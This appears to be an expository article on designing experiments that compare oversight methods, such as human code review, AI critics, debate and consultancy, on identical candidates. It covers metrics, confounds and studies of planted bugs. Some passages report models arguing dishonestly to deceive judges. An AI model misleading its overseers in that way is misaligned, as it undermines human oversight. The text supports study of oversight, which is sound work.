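# Comparing oversight methods on identical work: experiments that change only the reviewer

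## The parts of an oversight experiment

An oversight method is a way of checking work, such as having a person read code, having a second model critique an answer, or having a judge pick the winner of an argument between two models. Anyone who relies on AI systems has to choose among such methods. The most direct way to choose is to run an experiment in which every method checks the same work, so that differences in the verdicts cannot come from differences in the work.

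A software team that gets most of its code from a model might have two checks available: an engineer who reads each change before it is merged, and a second model that reads the change and reports what looks wrong. The team can find out which check catches more faults, but it first has to settle what counts as a fault, who decides that, and how much a catch is worth if the same check also rejects good code.

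### One patch from start to finish

In one such experiment, Guo, Gu and colleagues (*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, 2026) collected the work of coding agents on real bug reports from open-source projects. Coding agents are models that explore a code repository, edit files and run commands. The researchers asked other models, mostly smaller or older, to decide whether each patch fixed the reported bug.

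One of the patches is for Django, a Python web framework. The issue called for the `isnull` database lookup to reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check that rejects every value not in the pair `(True, False)`, and wrote a test for it. The patch edits the right place and looks finished, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still accepts 1.

The experimenters stored the patch and the agent's log so they could show the same material to each reviewer. To label the patch, they removed the tests the agent had added and ran the project's official tests, whose content no reviewer sees. A test that a correct patch would have made pass still failed, so the patch is labeled "faulty". A reviewing model then reads the issue and the patch and answers accept, reject or uncertain. The amount of supporting evidence it also sees depends on the arm of the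 experiment. In the main comparisons, the model votes five times and the majority vote is its verdict. Because this patch is faulty, a rejection counts as a catch and an acceptance as a miss.

Four parts do the work in that story, and each can fail.

The patch is the *candidate*, the piece of work under review. If the two checks receive different candidates, the check that gets the easier ones looks better than it is.

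The *reviewer* is the person or model that gives the verdict, or a procedure that combines several of them. A *review condition* is a reviewer together with its instructions, information, tools and budget. If two conditions differ in both method and budget, nobody can tell which difference affected the results.

*Ground truth* is the label, correct or faulty, that the experimenter uses to score the reviewer's verdict. Official tests can be too weak to detect a fault, or so narrow that they fail a good patch. In either case, a reviewer who was right gets marked wrong. Human labels can be wrong too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used models to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless".

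The *harness* is the software that delivers candidates to reviewers, collects their verdicts and computes the scores. Its errors are easy to mistake for findings. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) sent the same 47 design documents, each with nine planted defects, to four review conditions. In a pilot, Farrag matched the reviewers' remarks to the planted defects by comparing strings of text. This method made errors at different rates in different conditions, which alone can produce a gap in scores between two equally good reviewers.

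### Counting verdicts

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure code review. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers and cites an earlier review that counted 457 metrics across 112 studies. But four counts provide most of the information needed to compare reviewers.

Suppose the team has stored 100 patches and knows that 40 are faulty and 60 correct. The engineer reviews all of them, with these (invented) results:

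| | Patch is faulty | Patch is correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer rejects | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Engineer accepts | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of candidates that are faulty, here 40/100 = 0.40. It depends only on the set of patches, so it is the same for every reviewer. It was higher in the main set of Guo and colleagues, where 101 of 154 candidates were faulty (0.66).

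The *catch rate* is the share of faulty candidates that the reviewer rejects, 30/40 = 0.75. It is also known in other fields as sensitivity or recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct candidates that the reviewer rejects, 12/60 = 0.20. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table.

*Precision* is calculated across the top row instead, as the share of rejections that were right (30/42 = 0.71). This is the number that matters to a developer who receives a rejection, but it combines both columns, so it changes with the base rate even when the reviewer's behaviour stays the same.

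*F1* combines precision and catch rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

In terms of the counts, F1 is twice the catches divided by the sum of twice the catches, the false alarms and the misses, or 60/(60 + 12 + 10) = 0.73. This formula leaves out the 48 good patches that the engineer rightly accepted. *Macro-F1* includes them by computing F1 a second time with "correct" as the class to find, which gives 96/(96 + 10 + 12) = 0.81, and averaging the two scores. The engineer's macro-F1 is 0.77.

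The second model reviews the same 100 patches and rejects 36 of the faulty ones and 33 of the correct ones. The table below compares it with the engineer and with two reviewers that never look at the code.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
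| Rejects everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Accepts everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The team asked which check catches more faults, and the answer is the second model. But a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every fault, so this count alone isn't enough to decide which reviewer is better.

This problem also occurs in practice. On a development set of 11 faulty and 21 acceptable cases, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of each patch and of what might be missing from it, without verifying any of those suggestions. GPT-4.1 caught 0.91 of the faulty cases but also rejected 0.86 of the acceptable ones, which corresponds to 10 and 18 rejections. Its precision was therefore 10 out of 28, or 0.36, compared with the 0.34 expected from rejecting cases at random.

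The choice between the engineer and the second model is closer. The model catches 6 more faulty patches than the engineer but also rejects 21 more good ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the model is the better check if a missed fault does more than three and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. Otherwise, the engineer is better. F1 can't settle this because it weights misses and false alarms equally. A team that guards a payment system and a team that maintains an internal dashboard could reasonably choose differently from the same results.

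Two formulas share the name macro-F1. The one above averages the F1 scores of the two classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. In the running example, the engineer scores 0.77 with either formula, but the second model scores 0.63 with the first and 0.69 with the other for the same verdicts, which reduces the engineer's lead from 0.15 to 0.09.

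Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, checked which common measures stay the same when the mix of classes changes. Of accuracy, macro-precision, macro-F1 and macro-recall, only macro-recall does. With two classes, macro-recall is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct candidates accepted, and many papers call it balanced accuracy. The engineer scores 0.775 and the second model 0.675, while the two reviewers that never look at the code both score exactly 0.5.

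*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) shows why it helps to report the false-alarm rate alongside the catch rate. The paper describes a system that improves coding agents and their code reviewers together. On 337 patches that the final reviewer and an earlier one had both judged, the final reviewer rejected 81% of the failing patches, against 15% for its predecessors. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.52 to 0.64. If the paper uses the usual definition of balanced accuracy, these figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 11% to about 53%. The final reviewer separates good patches from bad ones better than its predecessors did, but much of the increase in catches comes from rejecting more patches of both kinds.

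A review does not fit a two-by-two table if the reviewer declines to decide. Guo and colleagues keep these abstentions in the denominators, so a reviewer that often answers "uncertain" has a lower catch rate and a lower false-alarm rate. They separately report the share of cases each reviewer decided.

Other reviewers return a list of remarks instead of a verdict, so the natural unit for scoring them is the single fault. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the catch rate per known fault under different reviewing conditions, using 339 stored implementations with 882 reference comments. Reviewers who saw only the code change and the repository recovered 23.03% of those comments on average, and reviewers who could also read the full log of the agent's work recovered 25.87%.

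False alarms are harder to count in such lists, because a remark that matches no known fault may still be true. In Farrag's experiment, a single reviewer given only the document made an average of 23.0 remarks per document, of which 18.46 matched no planted defect. Comparing remarks with the planted defects does not show how many of those were mistakes.

### Why experimenters use tasks with known answers

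Developers train and correct language models partly on people's judgements of their output, which works only as far as people can judge that output. McAleese and colleagues trained models to write critiques of everyday code and found that these critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid for code review. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

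The general problem is called *scalable oversight*, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working once the models reach or pass human-level performance. Experimenters have trouble scoring reviewers in this setting, because nobody can check a reviewer's judgment without knowing whether the work is right.

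*Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by choosing a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well they did.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the scheme further by replacing the experts with an existing answer key. Their participants could talk to an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. The questions were hard for them, either because the subject was specialised or because they had only five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

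*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two follow-up studies in which more structured forms of assistance gave no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The second study replaced live conversation with fixed model output, among other changes, partly because the first study had been hard to interpret. Participants who hold different conversations with the model also judge different material.

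An experiment with stored candidates keeps the answer key of a sandwiching experiment but drops the conversation. In Guo and colleagues' set-up, models as small as Llama-3.1-8B judge patches written by GPT-5.4, and official tests take the place of the experts. Such experiments can show how a reviewer handles work beyond its own ability. Applying their results to work beyond everyone's ability requires extrapolation, because a task has an answer key only if somebody was able to solve it or at least test it.

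### Earlier experiments in software inspection

The design is much older than language models. In *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had 74 people look for faults in four small programs containing a total of 34 known faults. Each person used three techniques: reading the code, testing it against its specification, and writing tests until every statement had run. They used each technique on a different program, so nobody examined the same program twice, but the group as a whole applied every technique to every program in use. The 32 professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading code than the average for the two testing techniques, although most of them were used to testing against a specification. One group of students did equally well with code reading and specification testing, and a second, smaller group showed no difference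 among the three techniques. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) applied the approach to requirements documents in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. According to Farrag's summary, inspectors who followed specific scenarios found more faults than those who used a checklist or no set method. Radiologists have long done something similar in reader studies, where several doctors interpret the same set of images.

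## What is confounded when each reviewer sees different work

A team that already uses two checks might try to compare them without an experiment, by looking up how each one did on the changes it happened to review. Their scores can then differ both because the checks differ and because the changes they reviewed differ. A little algebra separates these two effects.

Write Y(r,k) for the score of reviewer r on candidate set k. The score can be a catch rate, a precision or anything else computed from verdicts. Reviewer A has worked through set k1 and reviewer B through set k2. Adding and subtracting B's score on k1 gives

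Y(A,k1) − Y(B,k2) = [Y(A,k1) − Y(B,k1)] + [Y(B,k1) − Y(B,k2)]

The first bracket is the *reviewer effect*, the difference between two reviewers on the same work. The second is the *candidate effect*, the difference between one reviewer's scores on two sets of work. The team knows only the sum, because B never reviewed k1. If both reviewers get k1, the second bracket is zero, so the team doesn't need to know how the two sets would have differed.

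The team could just as well have added and subtracted A's score on k2, which might give a different reviewer effect because A can beat B on one kind of work and lose to B on another. So an experiment with identical candidates measures the reviewer effect only for those candidates.

### Ways in which the work can differ

A *confound* is a second difference between conditions that could explain a result instead of the difference under study. The simplest one here is the base rate. With base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f,

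precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 checks 1,000 candidates. If 500 are faulty, it catches 400 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so its precision is 80%. If only 100 are faulty, it catches 80 and raises 180 false alarms, so its precision is 31%. The reviewer is the same, so the whole 49-point gap is due to the candidates.

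A team that knows which candidates were faulty can avoid this problem by comparing catch rates and false-alarm rates instead. That doesn't help when the faults differ in difficulty. Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones, while reviewer B catches 80% and 40%. A is better at both, but the team sends A most of the hard cases:

| Reviewer | Easy faults caught | Hard faults caught | Overall catch rate |
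| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |
| B | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% |

B would have caught 48% of A's faults (16 easy and 32 hard). The reviewer effect is therefore 58 − 48 = +10 points and the candidate effect is 48 − 72 = −24 points, so A appears to be 14 points worse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If somebody had marked each fault as easy or hard, the team could have compared the reviewers within each group and found that A was better, but it can't do this for differences that nobody recorded.

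The type of fault matters too. A model might be good at noticing a wrong comparison operator, while an engineer might know that two services have to change together. Whichever reviewer gets more of the faults it is good at finding will look better. The author's skill also matters, because a strong author probably makes fewer mistakes and leaves less obvious ones. A fault is easier to miss in a thousand lines than in ten, and a tidy patch with a confident description may get a less careful reading.

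Teams also send their riskiest changes to the reviewers they trust most. A team that thinks an engineer reviews better than a model might give the engineer the payment code and the model the internal dashboard, which leaves the engineer with the harder job.

A model that reviews its own output may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Giving every reviewer the same candidates doesn't remove this problem. If model A wrote everything in k1 and is compared with B, only A is reviewing its own work, and the reviewer effect includes that difference. The experimenter has to deal with it by choosing who writes the candidates.

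### Human and AI review of pull requests

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, keeps a record of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or close. Several groups used this record in 2026 to study human and AI review.

Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests written by coding agents, concentrating on 2,456 that had received comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes. Maintainers merged 68.37% (804 of 1,176) of those with comments only from humans and 45.20% (127 of 281) of those with comments only from review bots. The researchers conclude that such bots should support human reviewers rather than replace them, though they note that correlation does not imply causation.

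There are good reasons to expect a large candidate effect in that 23-point gap. A maintainer who has no interest in a change may never open it, so the bots leave the only comments and the change goes unmerged, whatever the quality of the review. Github-advanced-security, a scanner that posts alerts about possible security problems, had commented on 36 of the 98 bot-only pull requests that maintainers closed without merging. A pull request could enter the bot-only group only if a bot had commented on it, so these alerts probably brought many risky-looking changes into the group.

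The restriction to pull requests without a formal decision also affected the groups unequally. It excluded 653 pull requests, all of which had a human reviewer, so none came from the bot-only group. A reviewer had requested changes in 492 of them, so the other groups lost many cases in which a human had objected.

A review can lower the merge rate by stopping a faulty change or by driving away the author of a good one, so merging isn't ground truth either.

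To explain the low merge rate, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the share of comments on each of the 98 closed pull requests that mentioned a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. The share was 30% or less in 60.2% of these pull requests, which they take as evidence that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But they didn't measure this for the 127 merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy.

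Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. The code's authors adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from humans and 16.6% of those from AI agents. However, over 95% of the agents' comments concerned code improvements or defects, while human reviewers also asked questions, discussed tests and explained conventions. The periods also differed. Human conversations could date from any time since 2022, but the researchers counted a bot as an AI agent only from the day its developer announced agent capabilities, which for GitHub Copilot was in May 2025. Adoption also depends on the code's author, who may find it easier to ignore a bot than a colleague.

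In the same data, only 928 conversations had an AI agent reviewing code written by an agent. In 872 of those (94.0%), the agent was reviewing its own code, which leaves 56 in which one agent reviewed another's work. Anyone who used the 928 conversations to judge how well AI reviews AI-written code would mostly be measuring self-review.

Restricting the comparison to the same repositories removes some of the differences. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, did this for pull requests written by agents and by humans, and still found that the two kinds went to different reviewers:

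| Author of the pull request | Reviewed at all | Of those: only AI reviewers | Only humans | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent (9,616) | 71.08% | 57.63% | 8.08% | 34.29% |
| Human (5,574) | 65.48% | 52.93% | 25.21% | 21.86% |

In this sample, humans wrote 62% of the pull requests that only humans reviewed, but 33% of those that only AI agents reviewed. Any difference between the two kinds of reviewer could therefore partly reflect who wrote the code. Human reviewers also did different work depending on the author. On agent-written pull requests, 25.92% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.63% on human-written ones.

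These studies are still useful for understanding current practice. They show that pull requests with only bot comments are less likely to be merged, and that authors ignore most suggestions from AI agents. Zhong and colleagues also found that 85–87% of the conversations started by an agent ended after its first comment. But the studies don't show what would have happened to the same pull requests under a different reviewer.

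### When the method decides which answer is under review

Some oversight methods change the candidate as part of the procedure. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The choice of which answer the consultant defends sets the base rate, which is how often the consultant argues for the correct answer.

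In *assigned consultancy*, the consultant argues for an answer chosen at random, which is the wrong one half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used this as its baseline. Humans did the arguing, and judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Let p be the share of consultancies in which the consultant defends the right answer. Let a be the judge's accuracy in those cases and w the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Then

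accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × w

A judge who always agrees with the consultant has a = 1 and w = 0, so the judge's accuracy is p. With random assignment, this judge scores 50%. If the consultant instead argues for its own answer, and that answer is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. Random assignment thus penalises deference much more than ordinary use of the model would.

We can estimate this effect from the human consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, so w = 0.60. If honest and dishonest consultancies were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that a was about 0.88. With those values, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. This assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, but they would probably trust it more.

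The alternative is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) introduced the term for a setup in which developers also train the model to be as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used the term without requiring that training, and compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater chooses its answer and an opponent argues for the other one. On tasks where the judge had to rely on the debaters or consultant for information from a text, weak model judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges again did better with consultancy. Open debate had a clear advantage only when the model had chosen the wrong answer.

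Assigning answers to consultants also changes how hard the wrong ones are to judge. When Michael and colleagues used AI models as consultants, judges were right 87% of the time with dishonest consultants and 74% with honest ones, perhaps because the models argued so badly for answers they had been told to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them itself. Models' sincere mistakes seem to be harder to detect than wrong answers they defend on instruction.

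Random assignment does have advantages. It makes the consultant wrong in half the cases, and those are the cases oversight is for. It also gives consultancy and debate the same chance level, which is why *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes its 50% assignment as a fair comparison. An experimenter who worries about a model that deliberately misleads people may not want to assume it will be right 75% of the time.

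Reporting a and w separately avoids much of this dispute, since readers can insert their own value of p. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used the split to correct for an uneven mix of consultants. A separate random draw for each consultancy had given some human judges more wrong consultants than others, so the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy with right and with wrong consultants and gave the two equal weight.

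Another option is to give the judge arguments for both answers in every condition. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls this *double consultancy*. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other, and the judge reads both. Comparing it with debate shows the effect of letting each side refute the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge instead labels the first model's own answer, with or without a critic.

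### The confirmation-bias experiments

*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, examined what happens when people know that a model is usually right. It began by reanalyzing data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the questions taken from MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialist subjects, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.52 human turns, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 5.60. In a replication, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. On the reading-comprehension questions, there was no significant difference.

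Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can produce a better score than the person or the model could reach alone, without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. It stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The explanation is plausible, but turn counts are weak evidence for it, because nobody assigned participants to short or long conversations, and a difficult question could lead to both more turns and more wrong answers.

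In the first new experiment, 192 people recruited online each received four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Few participants were likely to know much about these subjects. The model's stored answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone questioned the model freely.

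Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's stored answer. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned test found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis did find that those who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 20-point gain on those would have raised the overall score by only 5 points. The possibility of a bonus payment had no significant effect.

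In the live conversations, the model also sometimes supported a different answer from the stored one that the experimenters used to classify it as right or wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the stored answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, without overtly contradicting itself later.

The second experiment therefore used fixed text. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through the same 48 questions, each with a stored answer from GPT-4. 75% of these answers were correct. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

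The extra questions did not help. The group that received them was right 73% of the time and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). Assuming groups of equal size, the reported spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to about 1 point better, so a large benefit is unlikely for these questions and this form of help. Among the first 67 participants, the group with the extra questions did significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who received revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the extra questions were likely to help a non-expert, so the result may apply more to poor guidance than to guidance in general.

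The paper's title refers to its finding that participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after looking for evidence, even when the answer was wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than everyone in the main experiment, though the group of ten was small and not randomly assigned.

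In the 2025 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The published version of *Confirmation bias* limits its null results to the simple methods tested and stresses that they provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. A method that beats assigned consultancy may still do no better than a judge who simply trusts a good model, so experimenters should report that judge's score as well.

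### Random assignment of different work

Identical candidates are one way to deal with the candidate effect, and random assignment is another. If a coin toss decides which reviewer gets each patch, the sets k1 and k2 will still differ, but the assignment favors neither reviewer, so the candidate effect is zero on average over many repetitions. This holds even for differences that nobody has thought of or recorded.

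Random assignment leaves noise in the comparison, because in any single experiment one reviewer may happen to get the easier patches. In the example above, if half of all faults are easy, reviewer A catches 70% of faults overall and reviewer B catches 60%. If each receives 100 faults at random, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so B would score higher than A in roughly one experiment in fifteen. Giving both reviewers the same faults usually reduces this noise as well.

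Random assignment is often the only practical choice in live use. A working team can rarely do two full reviews of each change, and once the author has fixed what the first reviewer found, the second would see different code. Some effects also occur only when the review has consequences.

Meta found one of these effects while testing a tool that drafts code to address a reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials in which one group got the drafts and the other didn't. In the first, which ran for five weeks in late 2024, changes spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029). Reviewers felt obliged to check the drafted code as well as the author's. The team then hid the drafts from reviewers by default and ran a second trial, in which time in review rose by only 0.42% (p = 0.86).

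The researchers conclude that the new design was safe, but the second trial was not precise enough to establish that. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −4% to +5% for the effect on time in review, which does not rule out most of the slowdown seen in the first trial. Neither trial measured whether reviewers caught more faults, because Meta had no ground truth for the changes.

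After the trials, Meta gave two newer models to everyone, one after the other, without a control group. The share of usable comments for which authors applied the drafted code rose from 10.53% with GPT-4o to 16.13% and then 19.75% with the newer models. Those figures come from different weeks and different comments, so they include an unknown effect from differences in the comments themselves. The team had also run all three models on the same 206 stored comments, where they reproduced the engineer's final code exactly in 59%, 63% and 68% of cases. These results support the ranking of the models, but they can't show how much of the near doubling in live use was due to the models.

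## Building a fixed set of candidates

The experimenter prepares the full set of candidates before the first review. This means choosing tasks, having an author attempt them, determining which attempts are faulty and which are correct, removing anything that gives the answer away, storing the result, and settling the analysis plan. Although every reviewer gets the same set, a defect in it can still favour one of them.

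### Choosing tasks and authors

The choice of tasks limits what the results apply to. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 code-review tasks from 98 popular open-source repositories. They prepared another 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, where the same reviewing models performed up to 25.5% worse. One reason is that a reader could see the bug in the code change itself in 46.1% of the public tasks but only 22.8% of the private ones. Adjusting for this explained about a fifth of the gap. Memory could account for some of the rest, because the models may have seen the public projects together with the later fixes but can't have trained on the private code.

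Each task also needs a clear answer. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban. In the medical set, experts marked only 222 of 319 samples as unambiguous and ready to use.

An author, either a person or a model, then attempts the tasks. Using a single author keeps differences between authors from affecting the comparison, but the result then depends on the kind of mistakes that author makes, and it is harder to tell why one reviewer beats another. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work from a single model, each with five planted errors. One review by that model in a fresh session plus one by a different model matched 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model. The gain may come from GPT-5.4, the strongest outside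 reviewer, being better at reviewing, rather than from combining models with different blind spots, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

The remedy is to cross authors with reviewers, which means that every reviewer judges work by every author. Suppose models A and B both attempt the same tasks and then review all the results, with these (invented) catch rates:

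| | Faults in A's work | Faults in B's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 50% | 70% |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 60% |

An experimenter who used only A's work would conclude that B is the better reviewer by 10 points. With only B's work, A would look better by 10 points. Over both columns they are equally good, at 60%, and each is worse than the other at reviewing its own work. Writing s(r,a) for the catch rate of reviewer r on author a's faults, the self-review effect is

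½[s(A,A) + s(B,B)] − ½[s(A,B) + s(B,A)] = 55% − 65% = −10 points

Both authors have to attempt the same tasks, or the columns will also differ in difficulty. With only two models, the calculation can't separate the effect of self-review from some other reason that A is suited to reviewing B's work and B to reviewing A's. A third or fourth author helps with that but adds more candidates to label. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

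### What the reviewer receives with the work

A patch usually comes with other material, such as a description, test results, and the author's name and explanation. All of this can affect the reviewer's verdict, so it is part of the candidate, and each item has to be the same in every condition unless it is the declared treatment. This includes any authorship label, since reviewers may judge the same code differently if they think a machine wrote it.

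Yang and colleagues found a case of this in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A condition in the code was wrong, but according to both a comment beside it and the pull request's description, the code did what its author intended. All the models in the comparison accepted the faulty condition. If some models had seen the description and others had not, its influence would have looked like a difference in ability.

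In Song's experiment, some reviewers received the original request along with the work, while others received only the work. Comparing the author model's fresh-session review, which saw only the work, with a review by an outside model that also saw the request changes both the reviewer and the information. Song therefore added conditions in which the outside models saw only the work. Even in these conditions, the models ran under different system instructions.

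If someone plants a fault in a patch after its author has tested it, the old test results no longer apply to the code. The experimenter should rerun the visible tests on the edited version and use the same rule for every candidate when deciding whether to leave the author's explanation unchanged.

### Three sources of faults

Experimenters can plant faults, collect faults that somebody later fixed, or make pairs in which a small edit turns a sound piece of work into a flawed one.

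| Source | What is known | What is artificial | Why results may not carry over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted fault | What somebody changed, and why it should matter | The author of the work didn't make the mistake | Real mistakes may be of other kinds, or easier or harder to see |
| Natural fault with a later fix | Somebody noticed a problem and changed the code | Only faults that people found, described and fixed can enter | Faults that everyone overlooked are missing |
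| Minimally edited pair | Exactly where the two versions differ | There is one targeted flaw, and often a sound version to compare it with | Real work can have several flaws and comes without a sound twin |

For CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 bug-finding model, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, a step they called tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and raters later used these descriptions to help decide whether a critique had found the bug. For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs that earlier raters had pointed out in ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught.

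The source of the bugs can affect which reviewer looks better. CriticGPT without its additional search step missed substantially fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it could write less comprehensive critiques than ChatGPT. These results don't isolate the effect of the bugs' source, because the measures differ and ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT did beat ChatGPT on natural bugs when the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with similar effort. They still list the difference between planted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation.

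*FindTheFlaws* combines errors from different sources. Those in its medical set are all real mistakes that models made on questions selected to trip them up. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for a set of graduate-level science questions, and models wrote those for a set of theorem questions. Even a planted error can be hard to identify. When the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, its description of the first error matched the solution author's in only 78.5% of cases.

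Recording what is wrong with each flawed candidate is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can reject faulty work for the wrong reason. On the medical set, the best model scored an F1 of 0.94 for separating correct from flawed solutions (with "correct" as the positive class), but identified the actual error in 80% of the flawed ones. The best model found the flaw in only 40% of the programming arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

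### Natural bugs in CRBugBench

Half of the public tasks in CRBugBench contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the code was merged. The other half contain bugs that people reported after the merge. To find the change that introduced each of these later bugs, Yang and colleagues took the lines that the fix had deleted or modified, found the earlier commits that had last touched them, and traced those commits to a pull request. This method can identify the wrong change if the last commit to touch a line only tidied it up, so they had a model check the 1,168 best matches, which left 736. Removing poorly described bugs left 689, from which they drew the 500 tasks.

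They also checked 40 randomly chosen bugs from both halves by hand and judged 37 of them real defects that a reviewer could have detected (92.5%, 95% interval 80–97%). Most of the labels are therefore probably correct, though the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 20%.

In its first five comments, the best model, Claude Opus 5, reported 79.6% of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2% of those found later, an average of 71.9%. Yang and colleagues compare this average with 50% for the human reviewers and estimate that humans and the model together would catch 82.1%.

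The human score depends on how the set was built. Humans caught every bug in one half and missed every bug in the other, so they score 50%. Adding the model's catches from the second half brings the combined score to (100 + 64.2)/2 = 82.1%. If four fifths of the tasks had come from the later reports, the human reviewers would have scored 20%. The researchers note that their pipeline found similar numbers of caught and missed bugs, but those numbers depend on how many comments and fixes they sampled from each repository. The set is much better suited to comparing models, since none of them influenced which bugs people had found.

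### Edited pairs in Tampered ML

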